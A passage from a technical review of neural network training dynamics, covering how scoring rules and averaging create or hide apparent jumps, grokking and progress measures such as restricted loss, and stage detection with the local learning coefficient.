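The clamping and nucleation accounts predict different results when researchers restart a network from a checkpoint in the plateau. If the jump came at step 10,000, for example, researchers could make many copies of the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 8,000, then continue training each copy on the same kind of data in a new random order. They would leave the learning rate schedule and the optimiser's stored values unchanged.

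| | Parts grow smoothly together | Missing parts must align by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Further wait from step 2,000 | About 8,000 steps | 10,000 steps on average |
| Further wait from step 8,000 | About 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps on average |
| Variation among copies | Small | Standard deviation about as large as the average |

The last column assumes a memoryless process with an average wait of 10,000 steps, and that no parts are completed between the two checkpoints. Under these assumptions, about 18% of the copies from either checkpoint would succeed within 2,000 steps.

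A shorter wait from the later checkpoint would not rule out nucleation, because the original run might have completed a part in the meantime. Researchers would need to restart from many points along the plateau. The remaining wait should shrink steadily if parts grow smoothly, whereas if parts must align by chance, the wait should stay level and drop only when a part is complete. The test would also need a hard task, since Dong found nearly fixed waits on easy ones.

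Comparing ordinary training runs can't distinguish chance alignment from smooth growth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared ten Pythia runs at each of several model sizes and found that the same ability appeared at widely varying steps, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Either explanation could account for this, because smooth growth can take longer from some starting weights than from others. In the three-factor model, starting each number at 0.005 instead of 0.01 roughly doubles the wait. Restarting many copies of one checkpoint removes this source of variation.

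The Pythia study suggests that much of the network was ready just before the jump. When the researchers inserted attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had an ability into the checkpoint before it, they recovered most of the later performance, though they usually had to change several heads together. This experiment doesn't show whether those attention patterns had been growing or had yet to align by chance. In Gopalani and Hu's small network, attention to the correct positions grew during the plateau, so copies restarted from later in the plateau should need less time to finish.

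## How averages hide steps and scoring rules create them

Researchers often notice a jump in a training curve before they look for the circuit behind it. But the curve's shape also depends on how they score each answer and which answers they average together. Some scoring rules can make steady improvement look like a jump, while averaging answers that improve abruptly at different times can produce a smooth slope.

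### How scoring creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known case that scoring rules can create jumps. The paper is about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but its argument applies equally to checkpoints.

Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$.

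| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact match stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A small test can hide the early progress. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

The size of the effect depends on the length of the answer. If per-token accuracy rises at a constant rate from 0.5 to 1 over a whole run, exact match on ten tokens goes from 10% to 90% in about 39% of the run. With 100 tokens, the same rise takes about 4%. Exact-match scoring of short answers therefore can't explain a very sharp jump unless per-token accuracy also rose quickly.

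The same multiplication occurs in a circuit with several essential parts, where it changes the network's output, but here it happens only in the scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When the team scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. However, the two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the test could have missed a jump between those sizes.

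As in the Anna Petrova example, multiple-choice accuracy records only the model's top choice, so a smooth change in the model's probabilities appears as a step when it crosses a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general form of this effect. But accuracy over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same time.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, were measured with exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They conclude only that scoring explains some of the reported jumps, and they do not rule out genuine ones.

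### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Other researchers have found sudden changes that remain even under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and plotted their performance on 12 tests against training loss. Performance improved smoothly from the start on eight tests, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

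Two of those four tests were MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored them by the probability of the correct option. This is good evidence that the scoring rule did not create the threshold. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the result supports a late start more than a fast transition. The models might have needed to learn the multiple-choice format first, although another test with a similar format showed no threshold.

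The same study shows how a continuous score can mislead. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve before the models did better than chance. With four options, a model that confidently picks one at random averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A similar effect could have smoothed LaMDA's curves.

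*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where performance still jumps under continuous scores, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below the cutoff for a jump, even though the last increase is 70 percentage points.

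A transition that appears only in a specialised score needs more careful interpretation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a 3.6-million-parameter model trained to produce Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. A transition appeared in statistics such as the number of correct words, but not in the loss. A word is correct only if all its characters are right, so the exact-match effect could explain at least part of this result.

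### How averaging hides steps

Counting wrong tokens avoids the exact-match problem, but it adds up errors from different positions in the answer. If a network learned each digit of a sum suddenly, but at different times, the total number of errors could still fall smoothly.

Suppose a test has 10,000 examples, and the loss on each one falls from 2 to 0 within 50 steps. If these drops are spread evenly over 10,000 steps, the average loss falls in almost a straight line. The average would look much the same if every example improved slowly throughout the run. The loss curve steepens visibly only if many examples improve together, as happens briefly when induction heads form.

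In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer network (the student) that learns to imitate another (the teacher). They proved that the student learns each of the teacher's neurons abruptly, but at very different times. When the teacher has many neurons whose importance follows a power law, these abrupt steps add up to a total loss that also falls as a smooth power law.

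A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with both abrupt circuit formation and gradual reweighting. To distinguish them, researchers have to divide the loss into parts, and how they divide it can affect what they find.

### One large drop or several small ones

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied a drop large enough to show in the total loss in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained three copies of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. In every run, the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, up to a tenth of the 300,000 they analysed.

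Two changes happened during this drop. At its start, some attention heads quickly began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this "syntactic attention structure". They measured it by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked the right words. This score soon levelled off, but the loss kept falling. Then the model rapidly improved at picking the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

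Both changes remained abrupt under continuous scores. The team scored the attention structure by the amount of attention on the correct word, and grammar by the relative probability of the correct sentence.

To find out whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on masked words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

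| Training | Loss on masked words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout also prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. When the team made the structure appear at a different time, the improvement still came after it. This is much stronger evidence that the improvement depends on the structure than the two changes coinciding would be. But the suppressed model still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned some grammar in another way. The penalty may also have affected other uses of attention between linked words. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of this structure did not have better grammar.

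With suppression, the loss also began to drop earlier, at about 6,000 steps, and fell more gradually. Chen and colleagues compared how well the models predicted a masked word from surrounding passages of different lengths. In ordinary training, predictions improved abruptly at every length at about the same time. In the suppressed model, they improved first for the longest passages and then for shorter ones, in smaller steps that hardly showed in the total loss.

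The contrast may be partly an artefact of checkpoint spacing. The ordinary model's drop came later in training, when the team saved checkpoints less often, so changes that looked simultaneous may have happened one after another. The evidence for separate steps in the suppressed model doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Chen and colleagues knew which kind of structure they were looking for. In contrast, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden steps without choosing a skill in advance. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides the loss by example and by direction of movement through the space of weights. It has three stages:

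1. Choose the directions. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen.
2. Divide the loss. For each example and direction, estimate how much movement along that direction changed the example's loss between checkpoints, then keep a running total.
3. Group the examples. For each direction, cluster the examples whose running totals have similar curves.

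The estimated change for example $x$ along direction $b$ is

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx g_b(x)\,\delta_b + \tfrac12 h_b(x)\,\delta_b^2$$

where $\delta_b$ is the distance that the weights moved along $b$, $g_b(x)$ is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, and $h_b(x)$ is an estimate of its curvature.

For instance, suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and an example's loss has a slope of −2 along the first and 1.5 along the second. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15. POLCA records a drop of 0.2 along the first direction, although the example's total loss falls by only 0.05.

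Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they clustered examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched each digit's position in the answer but did not separate digits that required carrying a 1 from those that did not. With POLCA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of digits that required a carry.

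The team also looked for the sharpest bend in each curve and counted the clusters whose bends came, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. They call these late bends "hidden breakthroughs".

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
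| POLCA with checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 86% | 30% |

The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They began with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one such cluster, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for some clusters changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same words stayed smooth.

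### Do hidden steps make learning discrete?

Kangaslahti and colleagues take these results as evidence that learning typically consists of many breakthroughs at different scales. The clusters seem to capture meaningful skills, since the clustering used no information about carrying. But a match between a cluster and a skill doesn't show that the network learned the skill suddenly.

The selection of examples could exaggerate the steps. For each direction, the researchers removed examples whose loss rose along it, about half on average. They then grouped the rest by the shape of their curves and discarded outliers. The test for a hidden breakthrough also has no minimum size, so it finds the sharpest bend in every curve, even one without a clear step.

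Selecting examples by when they improved can create a step in their average loss, as a simple simulation shows. Suppose the loss on each of 10,000 examples falls by an average of 0.01 in every interval between checkpoints. Each interval also adds a random change to each example's loss, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which persists in later intervals. If we pick the 500 examples that improved most in interval 50, their average loss falls by about 0.22 in that interval and about 0.01 in each of the others, even though the same process generated every interval.

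POLCA compares whole curves, so its selection is less direct than this. The random directions provide a partial check, because they produced few hidden breakthroughs. But the loss changes steeply along high-curvature directions, so choosing those directions may still favour sudden-looking curves.

A better control would use one set of examples to find a cluster and another to measure its learning curve. Researchers could describe the cluster by a rule, such as "this digit requires a carry", and apply the rule to new examples from the same run. If the network learned the skill suddenly, the learning curve for the new examples should have the step too. The arithmetic results are a reason for caution, because the ordinary loss curves were not clearly distinct when the team grouped digits by whether they required a carry.

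Researchers should also run the whole procedure on artificial curves that improve smoothly apart from realistic noise. If it finds as many steps of similar size in these curves, the original steps are weak evidence for discrete learning. Even if a step along one direction is real, researchers still need to test whether it affects the output, because changes along other directions might cancel it.

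### Averaging over random seeds

Averages over training runs can also hide steps. If accuracy on a task averages 50%, every run might score about 50%, or half the runs might score near 100% and the rest near 0%.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found many cases closer to the second pattern. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy, but the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs increased gradually.

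The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. They also randomised part of the weights in each of 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter language model, then trained the copies on a mixture of news text and exam questions. The copies fell into two groups on MMLU. Some scored almost zero because they hadn't learned to give answers in the right format, while others scored 25% or more. The loss on the exam questions also formed distinct groups, but the general training loss did not.

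These were finished models, so the groups show that training can have distinct outcomes, but not how quickly any run reached them. Comparing many runs at an intermediate checkpoint would reveal more about speed. Suppose the ability starts to appear at times spread evenly over 10,000 steps. If the change takes 500 steps, about 5% of runs would be partway through it at a checkpoint late in that period, compared with about half if it takes 5,000.

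van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide suitable data for such comparisons. They added nine new training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten runs per size. Accuracy generally began to improve at around step 1,000, close to the time when induction heads form. Only two runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

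Averaging over seeds should therefore preserve the broad timing of early training, but it may still hide when each run learned a particular ability. That timing varied widely in the earlier comparison of Pythia runs. Even runs with similar average accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After step 3,000, they tested the models only every 10,000 steps, so these curves could miss timing differences of several thousand steps.

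## Progress measures and the case of grokking

Test scores and loss curves show when a network's behaviour changed but little about what was happening inside it beforehand. Researchers use progress measures to look for those earlier internal changes. The best-known ones come from work on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but gives correct answers on new data only much later.

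*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the first examples. In the most extreme one, a small transformer learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. It trained on half of the possible problems and was nearly perfect on them within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

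Grokking occurs mainly when training data is scarce. On one task, cutting the share of examples used for training by one percentage point increased the median time before the network generalized by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training problems and accuracy on new ones rise at closer to the same time. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 position paper, reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed. Even so, grokking became the standard case because the networks are small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm and then look for it in every checkpoint.

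### Hidden progress on parity problems

The idea of a progress measure is slightly older than that work. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity tasks in which $k$ of the $n$ input bits determined the label, and the network had to learn which ones. Error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

Two results count against the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search should sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million runs of a small problem, none did. Copies of a network with the same starting weights but different random batches also finished at similar times. Smooth growth predicts the same result for the restart test described earlier, although these copies started at step 0 rather than partway through the plateau.

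Barak and colleagues found that the first gradient already contains a weak signal about which bits matter. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start equal, the average gradient is larger on those bits than on the others by an amount proportional to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, which they call a Fourier gap. With $n = 50$ bits, $k = 3$ of which matter, the gap is on the order of 1/50. Each step therefore strengthens the weights on the bits that matter slightly more than the rest, long before the error drops.

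They defined a progress measure as a single number, computed from the state of training, that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. One of theirs was the largest change in any weight since the start:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

This measure grew during the plateau. Weights change in any training run, so the team also trained on random labels as a control, and the measure distinguished the two cases.

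### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, began by reverse-engineering a trained network. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, and each epoch was one update on all the training pairs. The optimiser applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

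The finished network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ by turning them into rotations:

1. The embedding, which converts each input into a vector, represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ at a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum.
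3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The network needs several frequencies because with only one, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. This network used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

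Ablations supported this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed all but the five key frequencies from the finished network's output scores, its loss fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those five frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

### Restricted and excluded loss

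Once the key frequencies are known, researchers can split the output scores of any earlier checkpoint into two parts:

$$z_t = z_t^{\text{key}} + z_t^{\text{rest}}$$

The first part contains the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. Restricted loss is the loss computed from this part alone. Like a keep-only ablation, it estimates how well the Fourier circuit would do without interference. Excluded loss is the loss after removing the key frequencies, like a knock-out. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs. If it rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the network has come to depend on the Fourier circuit for answers it could previously give from memory.

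The two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came during cleanup, when the Fourier circuit was already largely built. The circuit and the memorising components both raise the score of the correct answer on training pairs. On unseen pairs, the circuit still does this, but the memorising components add scores unrelated to the correct answer.

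Suppose only two answers are plausible for an unseen pair. The circuit gives the right one a lead of 6 points, and the memorising components favour the wrong one by 8. The right answer has a probability of 12%, although the circuit alone would give it 99.8%. If the circuit's lead grows to 8 and the memorising contribution shrinks to 4, the probability rises to 98%. The circuit's lead has grown by only a third, and it accounts for 2 points of the 6-point change, while reduced interference accounts for the other 4.

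Weight decay explains why training moves in this direction. After memorisation, the training loss is so low that the pressure to shrink the weights matters more. The Fourier circuit fits the same data with smaller weights, so the network can shed the memorised solution without losing accuracy. As Barez and colleagues recount, Varma and others developed this into a theory that circuits of different efficiency compete. The theory correctly predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise ("ungrokking") or generalise late but only partially ("semi-grokking").

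### How far the case supports reweighting

For about 8,000 epochs, the network had both a memorised solution and a growing Fourier circuit, and its training performance came to depend more on the circuit. The memorised solution then shrank. This is good evidence that the network changed slowly and that the two solutions overlapped for a long time before the memorised one was removed. The evidence for the removal comes mainly from the weights, since excluded loss had already levelled off. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply, and the embedding and output weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies.

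The grokking case is weaker evidence that both mechanisms were present from the start. The circuit formed slowly, but it seems to have been new, because the network made no apparent use of the key frequencies during memorisation.

Cleanup cannot explain every sharp drop on this task. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after some number of epochs. There was no separate memorised solution to clear away, so some part of the circuit's formation was probably abrupt.

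### The hindsight problem

Restricted loss can only measure progress toward a known outcome, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the network ends up using. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the researchers picked the five that mattered in the final network. If an earlier checkpoint had relied on other frequencies that later faded, restricted loss would not have shown this.

Selecting frequencies after training can also make their growth look steadier than it was. Imagine 56 quantities that all start at zero and take random steps with no tendency to rise. If we pick the five that finish highest, their average will end about 1.75 standard deviations above zero. At the midpoint, their average will be about half as high, and over many repetitions the average path is a straight line. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the Fourier result, because the selected frequencies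 also had to produce correct sums. But selecting them afterwards could still exaggerate how early and steadily they grew.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly object that existing measures describe properties of the solution without proving that the network needs those properties. They propose measuring the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, which requires no Fourier analysis. They report that this distance changes almost exactly as the test loss does. That makes it convenient, but it also means the measure can't reveal much about what happened before the test loss changed.

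A smooth measure may also combine parts that did not grow smoothly. In the modular addition network, 433 of the 512 MLP neurons worked mostly at a single frequency. Restricted loss could have fallen smoothly even if each of these neurons had switched to its frequency suddenly at a different time, just as sudden drops on individual examples can average out to a slope. Clamping is a more direct way to study the parts.

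### Predicting when the change will come

A progress measure in Barak and colleagues' sense should predict when a network will succeed, but restricted loss does not. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell in advance when the transition will happen. Although restricted loss had been falling for thousands of epochs before test loss dropped, they knew of no value of restricted loss at which that drop had to follow.

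In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to find such a level. Their measure, spectral entropy, is 1 if activity in the last hidden layer varies equally in every direction and 0 if it varies in only one. Entropy fell rapidly before generalisation in all ten main runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. They also fitted a formula to predict how many steps remained before generalisation. Its 95% prediction interval was about 6,000 steps either way, in runs that took 14,360 steps on average to generalise. The formula depends on a threshold that they set at the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, so this number also came from finished runs.

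Agreement among a network's units seems to be an even weaker predictor of when the network generalises. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) measured how many units in a layer shared the same dominant pattern, such as a frequency. Across nine tasks, the time when this agreement passed a threshold had a correlation of only 0.18 with the time when the network generalised.

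### Four runs with almost no warning

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested the older measures on a different problem. Its networks received two numbers from 0 to 47 and had to decide whether they had the same parity. If we lay out all 2,304 pairs on a grid, the correct answers form a checkerboard. Restricted loss therefore uses only the checkerboard part of the output, and excluded loss uses the rest.

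In four runs that grokked clearly, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The researchers had selected runs with a wait of at least 5,000 epochs, so this warning covered at most 1% of the wait. Measures based on Barak and colleagues' work did no better. The total movement of the weights levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern appeared in the last hidden layer only around the time the test loss fell.

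But the network was still changing during the plateau. Lin and Wang also resumed training from the full training state at many points along the plateau, raising or lowering weight decay for 500 epochs before returning it to its original value. Early in the plateau, these changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later, raising weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and lowering it delayed generalisation, with bigger changes having bigger effects. This ordering was present roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. A similar ordering appeared before visible generalisation in sparse parity and modular addition.

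Late changes also had less effect on which solution the network reached. The researchers drew a straight line through weight space between an altered run and the original, each at the point where it first reached 95% test accuracy. Networks along this line often had a much higher test loss than those at either end when the change was early, but this rise nearly vanished for late changes, which suggests that the course of training was fairly settled by then.

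The result counts against treating a flat restricted loss as proof that nothing is happening. It doesn't show that a checkerboard circuit was growing, because a network can respond more regularly to weight decay for other reasons. The method can't serve as a forecast either, because the researchers had to train each altered copy until it generalised to know how it had responded. The four runs are also unusual for this task, because only 105 of the 1,000 runs that Lin and Wang screened had a long enough plateau, a sharp enough rise and high final accuracy.

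### Two parts that learn at different speeds

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found more internal change before grokking, using a measure that doesn't require a known circuit. They split each network into an encoder, everything up to the last hidden layer, and a readout, the final layer that turns the encoder's output into scores. Either part could delay generalisation, because the encoder may not yet represent new examples well or the readout may suit only the training examples.

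They measured the encoder by its critical dimension. To compute it, they projected the encoder's representations onto a random set of directions and checked whether a linear rule could still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions at which this works at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to tell apart.

On modular addition, the composition of permutations and sparse parity, the critical dimension fell throughout training. Roughly 20–80% of the total fall for training examples, and roughly 5–50% for test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that favoured the training examples. This bias was usually strongest between when training accuracy became perfect and when grokking began, and it was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

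Chou and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns slowly but continuously while the readout learns faster. At the low end of the test range, however, only 5% of the improvement came before the rise in test accuracy, and a defender of abrupt formation could fairly cite that case as evidence. The averages also come from only three random seeds per setting.

The same measures can help identify delays that have a different cause. An earlier study reported grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, when a network started with weights more than four times their usual size and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that the encoder got worse before test accuracy rose, and that final accuracy was only about 80%. A much simpler method can reach nearly 98%. The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data. A late jump in accuracy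 is therefore not enough to show that a good circuit was forming beforehand.

These results don't directly contradict those of Lin and Wang, because the tasks differ and an encoder could make classes easier to separate before its output contains any visible checkerboard. Computing the critical dimension on the parity-matching runs would help show whether the same kind of progress occurs during their plateau.

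### When a progress measure counts as evidence

Researchers should fix the measure and its threshold before examining the runs they will use as evidence. They can develop a measure on one set of runs and test it on another, as long as it doesn't depend on which frequencies each new run uses. Sivasankar chose the threshold, the random seeds and the main rules before doing the full set of runs. The study also shows why the starting level should be measured on untrained networks rather than random noise. On one task, 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.40 on the agreement measure, while the equivalent level for noise was 0.08. Compared with noise, ordinary features of an untrained network would have looked like early learning.

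A measure can stay flat because it misses a circuit that is already forming, so it needs to be checked before it can support abrupt formation. For modular multiplication, Sivasankar measured the same network activity with the answers listed in different orders. One order lists them as successive powers of a suitable number, which turns multiplication into addition and makes the network's frequencies visible. In all 60 networks, the measure crossed its threshold earliest with this order. With the ordinary order 1, 2, 3 and so on, it often stayed low until after the network had generalised. A flat measure could be checked by adding a weak copy of the finished circuit to an early checkpoint and seeing whether the measure detects it.

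The measured quantity should also have a causal role. Ablating the finished Fourier circuit shows that the final network needs it, but not that its early growth caused the later transition. To keep entropy from falling during training, Truong and colleagues mixed a tenth of another example's representation into each example's. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, or about 8,000 when they also held the overall size of the weights to its usual course. This is useful evidence, but mixing examples also makes the training signal noisier, which could cause a delay by itself. Sivasankar withdrew a causal claim from an earlier version of the study because its intervention had never changed the agreement between units.

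Finally, researchers need to compute the measure on runs that never make the transition. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. A signal that appears in both cases can't distinguish them. In all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first, and memorisation had a longer average lead time than any version of the agreement measure. But memorisation alone doesn't show that a general solution is forming. Truong and colleagues found that entropy also fell in MLPs that never grokked, so a fall in entropy is not sufficient for generalisation.

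Applying the same measures to existing comparison runs would show how often the measures give a false alarm. Power and colleagues' networks memorised one polynomial modulo 97 but did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the data. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 parity-matching runs, of which 823 ended below 95% test accuracy.

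## Detecting stages without knowing the circuit

Restricted loss is useful only once researchers know which circuit a network ends up with, and for most language model abilities they don't. Some researchers therefore track more general properties, such as how far the weights can move without raising the loss, or how varied a head's outputs are. Others use statistical tests for a shift in any measured curve.

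### The loss around a checkpoint

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how tightly the data constrain a network's weights near a checkpoint. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many different weights give the same output. Consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in the area. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks roughly as

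$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter halves the allowed width, so that direction adds ½ to $\lambda$. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and one in which it doesn't change adds nothing. Two weights can also share one constraint. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount has no effect, so $\lambda$ is ½ rather than 1.

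Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start a random walk at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$, using a method called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) that mixes gradient steps with noise. The estimate depends on how much higher the average loss $\ell$ is along the walk:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\overline{\ell(w)} - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

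Here $n$ is the number of data samples, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the walk favours low loss, and a further setting, $\gamma$, pulls it back towards $w^*$. For a single direction with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, the estimate comes to

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

When $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$, this is close to ½ however large $h$ is. The LLC therefore roughly measures the number of constrained directions and hardly changes when one of them becomes steeper.

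*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large $n\beta$ keeps the walk local but makes the estimate noisier, while a small $n\beta$ may let the walk move into the region around a different solution.

Bayesian learning gives the reason to expect stages in the LLC. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, and with $n$ samples it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately $n\ell + \lambda\ln n$, where $\ell$ is the region's loss and $\lambda$ is its LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. The more complex solution becomes more probable once $0.01n$ exceeds $10\ln n$, at about 9,100 samples. If we ignore the smaller terms, its probability rises from 10% to 90% within about 490 samples. Theorists call this a phase transition, but it is also a reweighting of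 two solutions that were available throughout.

Ordinary training differs because a network has only one set of weights at a time. *Patterning* (2026) describes the link between the two kinds of learning as a hypothesis that has some support but has not been proved.

### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They smoothed the curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then used other measurements to find what had changed in each stage.

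| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
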